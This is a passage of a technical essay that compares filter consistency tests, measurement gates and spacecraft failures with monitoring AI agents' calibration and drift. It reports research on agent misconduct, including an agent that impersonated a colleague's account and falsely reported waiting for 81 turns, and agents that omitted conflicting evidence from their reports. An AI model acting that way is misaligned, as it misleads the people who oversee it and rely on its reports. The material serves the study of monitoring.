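0.8 × ln(8/9) + 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.0444

per call. Reaching ln 20, which is 3.00, takes about 67 calls on average. The true average is slightly over 70 because the last failure usually carries the capital past 20. In the example with 160 successes in 200 calls, the final capital would be about 7,200.

The time to an alarm depends strongly on the true success rate.

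| True success rate | Average calls before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15 |
| 70% | 24 |
| 80% | 67 |
| 85% | 780 |
| 90% | usually no alarm |

The bet on 80% is poorly suited to an agent that succeeds 85% of the time. A bet on 85% would detect that agent's overconfidence in about 245 calls. An operator who doesn't know what success rate to expect can divide the initial capital between several bets and add up the results, which preserves the limit on false alarms.

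### The theory of sequential calibration tests

Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the agent's probabilities are right. If each e-value meets this condition given everything that happened before it, their product is the operator's capital in a fair or unfavourable game. Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, then caps the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α at α. The alarm level of 20 corresponds to an α of 5%.

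The idea of multiplying such ratios as data arrive goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed it into tests for weather forecasts. They describe a forecaster who plans to evaluate a new model after a year but notices after six months that it is strongly biased. An ordinary test at that point is invalid because the data prompted it. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year could cancel the first, and the model would pass. With e-values, she can test the model every day and reject it as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

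The tests also cover continuous quantities, such as temperature or the time a command takes. The forecaster supplies a probability distribution, and the test calculates the fraction of that distribution lying below the actual result. For a calibrated forecaster, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An overconfident forecaster's distributions are too narrow, so results often fall in the tails and the fractions cluster near 0 and 1. The tester bets that the fractions will show such a pattern.

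*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines a test much like the one for tool calls, but for a deployed model that makes yes-or-no predictions. Henzi and colleagues have already tested the calibration of such predictions in a credit application, according to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring models that predict loan defaults.

### Results that arrive late

A tool call returns its result at once, but an operator may not learn for days whether a patch works. The agent makes more predictions in the meantime, so simply multiplying the e-values is no longer valid.

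Suppose an agent submits five patches before learning whether any of them works, and all five depend on the same assumption. The agent gives each patch a 90% chance of working, which is correct because the assumption holds 90% of the time. If the assumption is false, all five patches fail and the operator's capital is multiplied by 2⁵ = 32, which immediately triggers a false alarm. The average multiplier for the group is about 3.7 instead of 1.

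An operator can instead keep five accounts, settle each account's current bet before placing its next one, and average the balances. But the average needs a higher alarm level if the operator wants to be able to stop at any time. For results that arrive k steps late, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses 2.718 × ln(k)/α, which is 87 for a delay of five steps, compared with 20 with no delay. Each account also receives only a fifth of the results, so detecting a true success rate of 80% would take several hundred patches.

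*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes another approach, which changes the running total so that the usual alarm level is valid again but severely reduces the test's ability to detect faults. An operator will therefore learn about overconfidence in tool calls much sooner than about overconfidence in finished patches, although the patches usually matter more.

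### Monitors for deployed language models

Calibration measured before release may not last. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the users' requests, the model, its tools and the documents it retrieves can all change. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most common way to watch for such changes is to score the system's outputs, often with another language model as judge.

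A falling score can mean that the system has become worse or that the judge scoring it has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the two with a fixed set of examples labelled by people. The current judge rescores these examples at regular intervals, and a sequential test compares its scores with the human labels. Changes to the system can't affect the fixed examples, so a growing gap between scores and labels must come from the judge. An existing monitoring method raised false alarms in 75% of cases when run on data in which nothing had changed.

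Reliable labels are expensive, which slows detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a language model answering questions that gradually changed. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor using only human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and one that also used another model's judgments raised an alarm at about step 500. False alarms stayed below the chosen limit of 15%.

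*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to individual agent runs. A separate model scores the run after every step, and the method compares how likely that sequence of scores would be in successful and unsuccessful runs. It raises an alarm when the scores are much more likely in unsuccessful runs, using a threshold set on a few hundred earlier runs with known results.

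This method detects runs that are likely to fail, whether or not the agent is overconfident about them. Calibrated scores don't by themselves keep false alarms low. Suppose 90 runs each have a calibrated 20% chance of success and ten each have an 80% chance. An operator who stops every run below 25% will stop 18 of the 26 runs that would have succeeded.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed the method to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them and caught 78% of the failures. Stopping runs whenever the raw score fell below 40% caught 84% of failures but also stopped 60% of successful runs. Few operators would accept even 31% if a person had to respond to every alarm.

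*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a betting alarm that an operator can check after each retrieval or tool call. The alarm can stop the agent, send the case to a person or force another search before the agent gives a risky answer.

### Comparing a system with its own past

Some monitors compare a system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Conformal test martingales, for example, rank each new score among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor's capital grows only if the ranks become uneven. *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version of this method for deployed AI systems.

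Farran uses such ranks to monitor calibration. The method raised false alarms in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated data streams, within its limit of 5%. It took an average of 77 results to detect an abrupt change and 1,919 to detect one that began in one part of the data and slowly spread. ADWIN, an older method that adjusts how much past data it uses, was faster in both cases and had fewer false alarms, though it offers no guarantee for longer streams. Four of the other existing methods raised false alarms in more than 89% of streams at their default settings.

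Farran's method detects a change in calibration, not poor calibration. If an agent says 90% and succeeds 80% of the time from its first day, its calibration never changes and the method should raise no alarm. An alarm could also mean that the agent's calibration has improved. The tool-call test has neither problem because it compares the results with the agent's stated probabilities.

A standard based on past data can also come to include the fault it should detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that scores recorded after a change gradually join the reference pool, where they make later scores look normal. Comparing each score with a fixed set of earlier data avoids this, though the comparison should allow for the set's limited size.

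### An innovation score for an AI agent

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a filter's innovation test. The agent worked on each HotpotQA question for 30 steps and retrieved a passage at every step. Vectors, or lists of numbers, represented both the agent's current understanding and each passage. The innovation was the distance between the two vectors, measured by the angle between them.

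At each step, the monitor squared the innovation and divided it by a fixed measure of how much innovations varied in normal runs. It averaged the last three results to get a drift score and raised an alarm when the score passed the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs.

From step 5 onwards, the search tool received a query for a different question. It returned real, readable but irrelevant passages, as might happen if an upstream fault sent the wrong request. The monitor detected drift in 79.2% of 120 episodes, after an average of 7.8 steps.

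The agent rarely recovered after an alarm. To recover, it could switch to another way of retrieving text, give new evidence less weight, or partly return to an earlier state. An episode counted as recovered if the drift score fell to 85% of the alarm level. This happened in 3% of detected cases, or about three episodes, and took four steps on average. The table also shows results with parts of the recovery system removed.

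| Version | Drift detected | Recovered, of those detected | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery system | 7% | 0% | – |
| Full recovery system | 79% | 3% | 4.0 |
| Without returning to an earlier state | 100% | 11% | 9.6 |
| Without reducing the weight of new evidence | 100% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Without switching retrieval | 78% | 0% | – |
| Full system, evidence delayed instead of misrouted | 79% | 12% | 6.5 |

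Episodes recovered only when the agent could change how it retrieved text. This makes sense, because an agent that receives only irrelevant passages can't reason its way back to the right ones. The other two actions seem to have made recovery less common, although according to the paper's discussion, returning to an earlier state made it more common. A higher recovery rate isn't necessarily better, because the drift score also falls if the agent accepts the wrong evidence.

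The agent without a recovery system adapted to the irrelevant passages until they no longer differed much from its understanding. Its drift score fell and it looked stable, even though it had moved far from the original question. The filter with the biased range sensor settled on a wrong answer in the same way.

The gap between 7% and 79% detection is harder to explain. In the published algorithm, the recovery system does nothing until the first alarm, so the two agents should have behaved alike until then and triggered alarms equally often. The agents may have differed in some other way.

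The 79% is difficult to interpret because the paper gives no false alarm rate for undisturbed episodes. If the alarm level was the 95th percentile of individual scores, 5% of scores from normal behaviour would exceed it. An episode contains ten separate windows of three steps, so if these were independent, about 40% of undisturbed episodes would trigger at least one alarm. The low figure for the agent without a recovery system suggests that the true rate may be lower, but measuring it would require a test on undisturbed episodes.

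Unlike NIS, which depends on the filter's reported uncertainty, Or's score divides by past variation and does not include the agent's confidence. The experiment therefore tests for change rather than overconfidence. An agent whose predictions had always been poor would have a large past variation, and so a normal score, however confident it was.

### Designs that act on mismatches

Some agents are designed to compare their predictions with observations as they work. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agent planned up to five actions at once and continued as long as the results matched its predictions. After a mismatch, it discarded the remaining actions and made a new plan.

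They compared the new method with an agent that reconsidered after every action. Across 28 combinations of model, planning method and task set, the two approaches' average scores differed by only 0.05 points out of 100, while the new method used 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price. Agents that carried out all their planned actions without checking scored 5 to 11 points lower.

On two sets of text-based tasks, the method also scored 3.7 and 5.2 points higher than one that replanned only when the environment reported a failure. This is good evidence that an agent can use mismatches between its expectations and observations to decide when to rethink its plan. It doesn't show whether the agent's confidence was accurate, because the expectations didn't include probabilities.

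*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses predictions to decide what an agent may treat as true. The language model can only propose claims, and it cannot declare its own theory confirmed or its task complete. To test a proposed rule, the model must record a prediction before acting, and ordinary program code then compares the prediction with what happened.

The evidence for this design is limited. In 52 runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unexplained rules, neither the full system nor any simpler version completed a level. The system did test and reject about three wrong theories per 400-action run. The clearest result was that the agent abandoned the plan it would otherwise have followed at essentially every step without a stored plan enforced by code, and at no step with one. That comparison covered one game with three runs per version, and one of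 the runs without the stored plan gave no usable figure. No experiment removed the recorded predictions, so their effect on the agent's beliefs is unknown.

Arjmandi also warns that a wrong theory can pass if the agent's experiments would give the same result under the right theory. The comparison code can be wrong too. In one run, a bug assigned 96 clicks to the wrong objects and made the agent appear to drift.

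Chang (2026), in *TRW*, addresses the different problem of when an agent should observe the world again. An agent planning a flood rescue keeps a model of which routes are open, but the water keeps rising and sending a drone to check costs money. Each claim in the model specifies something observable and a tolerance. If an observation differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, the system revises the claim and may pay for a new observation. It also observes again when a claim is too old or too uncertain for the action it supports.

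In one simulation, Chang compared this policy with looking every 600 seconds, using 80 missions for each.

| Average per mission | Adaptive checks | Every 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Actions based on out-of-date claims | 0.06% | 0.22% |
| Cost | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| People rescued | 198.0 | 201.2 |

The adaptive policy acted on out-of-date information less often but cost more and rescued slightly fewer people. In a second simulation, with different settings, it reduced actions based on out-of-date information from 1.6 to 0.6 per mission, rescued more people and cost less. It also made fewer observations and took nearly three minutes longer on average to detect sudden changes.

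Neither comparison isolates the effect of surprise, because the adaptive policy combines several reasons to look again. Chang removed them one at a time and found clear effects for only two: looking when a claim was about to expire or become too uncertain, and looking because a rule required fresh evidence for a certain kind of action. Removing the response to surprising observations had no clear effect.

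## Rejected measurements and independent checks

When a measurement disagrees sharply with a prediction, either one may be wrong. Most navigation filters use a gate, a rule that discards any measurement too far from the prediction. The gate protects the filter from faulty sensors, but it defines "too far" using the filter's own reported uncertainty. An overconfident filter can therefore discard the measurements that would correct it, so engineers need checks that don't depend on its estimate.

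### How a gate works

A common gate discards a measurement if the innovation is more than three times its predicted standard deviation. For a single measured quantity, that means an NIS above 9. If the filter is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the gate discards about one good measurement in 370.

The cart filter described at the beginning predicted a position of 50 m, and a sensor reading of 90 m would have moved its estimate to 82 m. A reading with an NIS of 320 is much more likely to come from a stray reflection than from ordinary noise. With a gate, the filter would have rejected the reading and used its prediction until the next one.

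Carpenter and D'Souza give a second reason for gates, which applies even if the sensors behave exactly as the designer assumed. An extended Kalman filter uses linear approximations that are accurate only near its current estimate, and a large innovation can push the correction outside that region. They therefore consider gates essential for an extended Kalman filter but unnecessary for a purely linear one.

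The gate is reliable only if the covariance used to set it is accurate. If a filter underestimates the standard deviation of its innovations by half, its three-sigma gate is actually a 1.5-sigma gate, which discards 13% of good measurements instead of 0.3%. The discarded measurements are also the ones that differ most from the filter's predictions.

### A gate that never reopens

The filter assumes a constant offset, but the offset really rises by 0.1 at every step, so the filter lags behind even without a gate. With a three-sigma gate and no random noise, the 60th innovation is 3.00, just inside the limit of 3.025. The 61st is 3.05, so the gate rejects it.

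From then on, the estimate stays at 3.05 while the offset keeps rising, so each innovation is larger than the last. The filter assumes no process noise, so its variance doesn't grow and the gate doesn't widen. After 100 measurements, the error is 6.95, but the reported standard deviation is only 0.13. The same filter without a gate has an error of 4.95.

With random noise, the share of readings that pass the gate would fall gradually. At first about half would pass, mostly those that the noise shifted back towards the old estimate. Once the gap reached 6, only about one in 700 would pass.

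Process noise helps in some cases, because it makes the reported variance grow after each rejection, which widens the gate. Suppose the designer assumes process noise with a variance of 0.01, as in the earlier example, and the offset jumps by 5 and stays there. The filter would reject 168 readings before its gate was wide enough to accept one. If the offset jumped and then kept rising by 0.1 per step, the gap between the readings and the estimate would grow faster than the gate, and the filter would never accept another reading.

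A correct filter with a working sensor would almost never reject ten readings in a row, so after a run that long, one of the two is probably faulty. The run alone doesn't show which, because an overconfident filter or a sensor with a constant error could produce it.

### Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the loss to a sequence that began with the satellite's estimate of which way it was pointing (its attitude).

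The satellite's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker measured its orientation from the positions of stars. A Kalman filter compared the two to estimate the gyroscopes' bias, which is the rotation they register when the satellite isn't turning. After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted the filter with a high gain so it would settle quickly and leave more time for observation. The bias estimate would briefly rise too high, then star-tracker readings would bring it down.

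This time the tracker apparently lost its lock on the stars soon after the restart. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. At that rate, the error in the estimated orientation reaches one degree in less than three minutes. The tracker was working steadily again about four minutes after the restart, but by then its readings differed from the estimate by more than one degree. The software rejected any reading that differed by that much, so it discarded correct readings for hours.

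JAXA's reasons for the rule are that star trackers occasionally produce bad readings and that an estimate based on gyroscopes usually stays fairly accurate without the tracker. The one-degree limit was also generous, at about 400 times the tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds. A wide limit rarely rejects good readings while the estimate is sound, but it can still reject them once the estimate has drifted far enough.

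The software used the satellite's reaction wheels to counter a rotation it had wrongly calculated, which made the satellite start to rotate. A sun sensor could have revealed this, because the solar panels were slowly turning away from the Sun. But the sensor was accurate only within 20 degrees and normal operation allowed 30, so the designers worried that relying on it would interrupt observations unnecessarily. The software instead calculated the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate, which was wrong, so this check couldn't detect the fault. By the last radio contact, the satellite was pointing about 123 degrees away from the Sun.

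The rejected readings were only one cause of Hitomi's destruction. As the wheels neared their limit, the software switched to thrusters, for which an operator had prepared wrong settings. The thrusters spun the satellite faster until its solar panels broke off. There had been time to act before then. The designers had discussed an automatic alarm for long gaps in star-tracker updates but decided to have ground staff handle such gaps, and the staff did not receive clear enough procedures.

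### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

A similar rule contributed to the loss of a lunar lander on 26 April 2023. The operator, ispace (2023), found that the measured altitude correctly rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The software treated the large difference from its own estimate as a sensor fault and rejected the altitude readings from then on.

The lander then completed its planned descent about 5 km above the surface. It was upright and moving at less than one metre per second, and its estimated altitude was zero. It continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

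ispace had included the rule to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed. The company had also changed the landing site after a major design review in 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The gate had therefore been tested against sensor faults more thoroughly than against a real change in altitude. A single bad reading and a cliff look alike at first, but after a cliff the new readings keep agreeing with one another.

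### Scores from accepted measurements

A gate also distorts the innovation test that engineers would use to find such a fault. Many tracking systems calculate NIS only for the measurements they accept, which leaves out the largest values. Or, in the 2025 study of gated filters mentioned earlier, calculated the size of this effect. For two measured quantities and a gate that accepts 95% of good measurements, the average for a correct filter is

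2 × (1 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 / 0.95) = 1.685,

instead of 2. If several measurements pass the gate and the tracker uses only the closest, the average falls further, to 0.91 with two candidates.

This makes a correct filter look too cautious and can make an overconfident one look almost correct. The table shows the effect of the same gate when the actual variance of the innovations is larger than the filter reports. It assumes Gaussian innovations with zero mean and ignores how the rejections affect later estimates.

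| Actual variance ÷ reported variance | Measurements rejected | Average NIS, all measurements | Average NIS, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 22% | 4 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 47% | 8 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 74% | 20 | 2.85 |

The average NIS of accepted measurements cannot exceed 3 here, however overconfident the filter is, so the share of rejected measurements is a much better indicator of overconfidence. That share is also less affected by a few extreme readings than the average NIS over all measurements, which a single value of 320 would dominate.

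Automatic tuning can turn the distortion into real overconfidence. In Or's simulations, a method that adjusted the assumed measurement noise to bring the accepted scores up to 2 set the variance about 20% too low. The filter then rejected 9.0% of its measurements, all of them valid, compared with 6.4% when the noise setting was correct. Dividing each accepted score by 0.842, the ratio of 1.685 to 2, largely solved the problem, leaving the tuned variance about 4% too high and the rejection rate at 6.1%. The filter's NEES was still above the expected value, so correcting NIS did not make the filter fully consistent.

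### Accept, inhibit and force

Operators sometimes know things that a gate does not. Carpenter and D’Souza recommend giving them a switch with three settings for each type of measurement:

- **Accept** uses a measurement if it passes the gate.
- **Inhibit** rejects it whether or not it passes.
- **Force** uses it whether or not it passes.

If operators know a star tracker is faulty, they can inhibit it without affecting the other sensors. If they have good reason to trust its readings over the estimate, they can force them into the filter.

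Forcing a measurement may have little effect. In the drifting-offset example, suppose an operator forces the 101st measurement after the gate has rejected the previous 40. The innovation is 7.05, but the gain is only 1/61, so the estimate moves by 0.12. To move it further, the operator would also have to raise the filter's covariance. The switch is useful only if someone notices the rejections in time, which is a serious limitation for a lander in its last minutes of descent.

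### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite use integrity monitoring, which tests whether the position error could exceed a stated bound and warns the pilot when it can't rule this out. The test uses redundant measurements and doesn't rely on a filter's accumulated confidence. The version that runs inside the receiver is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

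A receiver has to find four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. With only four, some combination of position and clock error will fit the measured distances exactly, even if one is badly wrong. A fifth satellite makes an exact fit unlikely when a measurement is wrong, so a fault can show up as an inconsistency. But the receiver can't identify the faulty satellite, because any four of the five still fit exactly. With six satellites, it can leave out each one in turn and test the remaining five. If one satellite is faulty, normally only the group without it will be consistent.

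The test uses residuals, the differences between the measured distances and those implied by the best-fitting position. If each distance has a typical error of σ, the receiver computes

Σ rᵢ² / σ²,

where rᵢ is the residual for satellite i. Without a fault, and with Gaussian noise, this follows a chi-square distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom for n satellites. A value above the chosen threshold indicates a fault.

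Passing the test doesn't show that the position is right, because a moderate fault could go undetected. The receiver calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that such a fault could cause. The protection level depends on where the satellites are, since an error in one distance can shift the position a lot while barely affecting the residuals.

In a simpler case, three sensors measure a cart's position on a track, each with a typical error of 5 m, and a computer averages the readings. The average has a standard deviation of 2.9 m. An engineer sets the residual test to give one false alarm in 100,000 checks and wants it to miss at most one dangerous fault in 1,000. The smallest single-sensor fault the test can detect that reliably is about 48 m, which would shift the average by 16 m. The protection level is therefore about 16 m, or about 27 m with only two sensors, plus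 a margin for ordinary noise.

The protection level is more than five times the standard deviation because it allows for a sensor that has stopped behaving as assumed. It also uses only the current measurements, so it doesn't shrink as more readings arrive, and an old error can't make it too small.

The alert limit and the time to alert depend on the operation. The alert limit is the largest safe position error, and the time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error exceeding that limit and the warning. For a non-precision approach, in which satellites guide the aircraft horizontally but not vertically, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets an alert limit of 556 m and a time to alert of 10 seconds. The chance of the error exceeding the limit without a timely warning must be no more than one in ten million per hour. If the protection level is larger than the alert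 limit, the receiver must report that it can't support the approach, even if its position is accurate.

These guarantees assume that faults are rare and independent. If two of the cart's three sensors were wrong by the same 48 m, the test would detect a disagreement, but leaving out one sensor at a time would identify the healthy one as faulty. If all three had the same fault, their readings would agree and the test would pass.

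### Agents that disregard contrary evidence

An agent built on a language model has no explicit gate for rejecting measurements, but it can still act as if it had never received contrary evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, even though two of its observations had shown what was wrong.

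The study also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. The agents never mentioned that evidence in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. Even when something flagged a problem and the agents changed their plan, they never fully removed the mistaken belief. The runs came from older public collections, and the language model Claude classified them. The analysis left out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

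*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could find a hidden fault in simulated gene networks where the correct answer was known. The models could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects. Where the available experiments could separate the true fault from another plausible one, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they identified the fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results favoured a different cause, but after 14 more experiments the agent still named G008.

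A gate discards a measurement after comparing it with a prediction. The models that Gogleva and colleagues tested could make this kind of comparison but had trouble working out what result each possible cause would produce. When given a full record of experiments and the result expected from each of two possible causes, they chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. This suggests having ordinary software calculate the predictions where possible and show the agent the mismatch.

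In other cases the evidence has some effect, but too little. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had ignored what they had just seen. Probes of the models' internal activity indicated that the agents formed a strong wrong belief immediately after acting, before they saw the result. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction but did not reverse it, much like a measurement in a filter with a small gain.

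*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour across more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents. In 68% of the reasoning records, an agent gathered a result and went on without using it. Only 26% showed an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. Some of the unused results may not have mattered. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

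Agents do respond to some contradictions. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers altered a record so that it violated a condition for the action an agent was about to take. This cut the agents' rate of acting by 54.5 to 70 percentage points. Removing a decisive record had less effect, and the agents still acted in about half of those cases. Agents may find it easier to use an explicit contradiction in a record than one they have to infer from several experiments.

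An agent may notice a conflict and still leave it out of its final report. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose prior answers conflicted with evidence they could find. On one set of research questions, GPT-5 acknowledged any uncertainty in only 1.6% of its wrong final answers. An instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised this to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. An operator could instead keep a separate log of results that contradicted the agent's predictions and what the agent did about each one. A long run of such results would be a reason to step in, as a long run of rejected measurements is for a filter.

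### Agents that accept faulty evidence

Agents that deferred to every tool result would accept the bad measurements that gates were meant to reject. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but false information. The models repeated the false information in 68% of cases when the tool was web search and 36% when it was a program that ran code.

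Models adopted the false search result 56% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. Some of the false results were absurd, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, and models adopted unrelated values like this in about one case in eight. In a smaller test of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, false search results replaced correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases.

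The models often made extra tool calls when the results were false, and some questioned a result in their reasoning but passed it on anyway. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools tested, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were working.

Agents can be too quick to dismiss good evidence and also too trusting of bad evidence. A single setting for how much an agent trusts its tools can't fix both problems. A way to tell whether the agent's estimate or the tool's measurement is wrong would help, but that usually requires a third source.

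### Second opinions from similar models

The cheapest third source is another language model, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

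*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that when models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

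Correlated errors make a second opinion less informative. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same option 87% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 5.7% of the time. Agreement still lowers the error rate from 10%, but by far less than if the errors were independent. Disagreement would expose about half of each model's errors.

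Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would, and adding more models could never raise that number above 1.3. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who both say 50% for unrelated reasons will always have identical errors.

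### Where independent evidence comes from

Integrity monitoring works because each satellite contributes its own measurement. A second model that reads only the first agent's summary has no independent evidence, just as Hitomi's software had none when it calculated the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate. The second model could be more useful if it read the original tool outputs or queried the database to check whether a payment had gone through.

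Wang, Wen and colleagues asked which controls could have addressed each of the 95 failures. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had left unused might have addressed 74% of them, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting might have addressed 43%. These figures are judgements based on the records, because nobody reran the agents with the controls. The 74% figure also depends on the judge using evidence that the agents ignored, and a similar model might ignore it too.

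A test that someone else wrote and that the agent can't edit is the closest thing a coding agent has to an independent measurement. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers built on the same models as the agents read the finished patches without running them and could barely tell working patches from broken ones. Running the hidden tests once showed which patches worked.

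## Repairing an overconfident estimate

Once a test shows that a filter is overconfident, engineers can make it report more uncertainty, stop it from counting false information, or reset it. Developers can do similar things with an AI agent and can also retrain it. The right repair depends on the cause. Making a filter report more uncertainty, for example, won't remove a constant error from its sensor.

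### Adding process noise

The simplest repair is to increase the assumed process noise, Q, so that the gain can't fall towards zero. When Q was zero, the filter for the drifting offset fell further and further behind. The table shows where the same filter settles when Q is above zero. The offset still rises by 0.1 per step, and the measurements still have a variance of 1.

| Process noise | Gain | Lag behind the offset | Typical total error | Reported standard deviation |
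|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The total error includes measurement noise, and a higher gain lets more of that noise into the estimate. With a process noise of 0.1, the reported error is slightly larger than the typical error, which is almost as low as any constant gain could make it.

A process noise of 0.1 corresponds to random movements of about 0.32 per step, three times as far as the offset really moves. The designer has to exaggerate the movements because the filter models them as random.

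The extra process noise can be temporary. Carpenter and D’Souza note that operators may add it around a known manoeuvre, when the motion model is least reliable.

They also recommend a way to keep a filter from becoming too sure of a sensor's bias. If the filter treats the bias as constant, its variance falls towards zero and the estimate goes stale. If the filter treats the bias as a random walk, the variance can grow without limit during a long gap in the measurements. Their preferred model, called first-order Gauss–Markov, moves the variance towards a fixed limit L. After a time t without measurements, a variance p becomes

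p e^(−2t/τ) + L (1 − e^(−2t/τ)),

where τ is the time in which the bias's correlation with its earlier value falls to about 37%. Suppose the filter knows a bias to within 1 m and the limit is 5 m. After a gap of length τ, its uncertainty is 4.7 m, so it will give new measurements considerable weight. The drawback is that the estimate of the bias also decays towards zero during the gap, even if the real bias hasn't changed.

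### Fading memory and underweighting

A fading-memory filter multiplies its variance, P, at every step instead of adding to it. If the drifting-offset filter divides P by 0.73 before each measurement, it settles at the same gain as before, 0.27. Each reading then has 73% of the weight of the next one, so readings from ten steps ago hardly matter.

A fading-memory filter is easier to tune than process noise because the designer chooses one number instead of a whole matrix. But its variance grows exponentially when measurements stop. After 50 steps without a reading, the filter with a process noise of 0.1 would report a variance of 5.3, while the fading-memory filter would report more than a million unless the designer had suspended the fading.

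Underweighting reduces the gain only when the prediction is poor. It prevents the sudden overconfidence that an extended Kalman filter can develop after a very precise measurement. In one dimension, the gain becomes

K = P / ((1 + β)P + R),

where β is the underweighting factor. Bill Lear designed the version that flew on the Space Shuttle. It used a factor of 0.2 while the uncertainty in position exceeded 1,000 m, and zero otherwise.

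For example, suppose a filter has an uncertainty of 3,000 m in one dimension and a sensor with a typical error of 10 m. Without underweighting, it would report an uncertainty of about 10 m after one measurement. With a factor of 0.2, the variance can't fall below a sixth of its previous value, so the uncertainty is about 1,225 m after the first measurement and 500 m after the second. The factor then switches off, and the third measurement brings the uncertainty down to about 10 m. By then the estimate should be good enough for the straight-line approximation to work.

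The factor should depend on how nonlinear the measurement is. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend simulating the flight beforehand to find the ratio of the neglected error's variance to the prediction's variance. The factor should be at least as large as that ratio. In the lidar example, with two spacecraft 1 km apart, the ratio is 0.25/500, or 0.0005.

Zanetti and colleagues calculated a factor of about 0.002 for the same example, using an upper bound on the curvature that is easier to compute. With this factor, the filter calculates a standard deviation of about 1.1 m after the first lidar reading, instead of 0.1 m. The ordinary filter's actual errors were about 0.7 m, so the underweighted filter's standard deviation is somewhat too large.

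Engineers have also tried increasing the assumed sensor noise, R, to get the same effect. Carpenter and D'Souza advise against this because the neglected error depends on how poor the prediction is, not on how noisy the sensor is.

### Rescaling an agent's confidence

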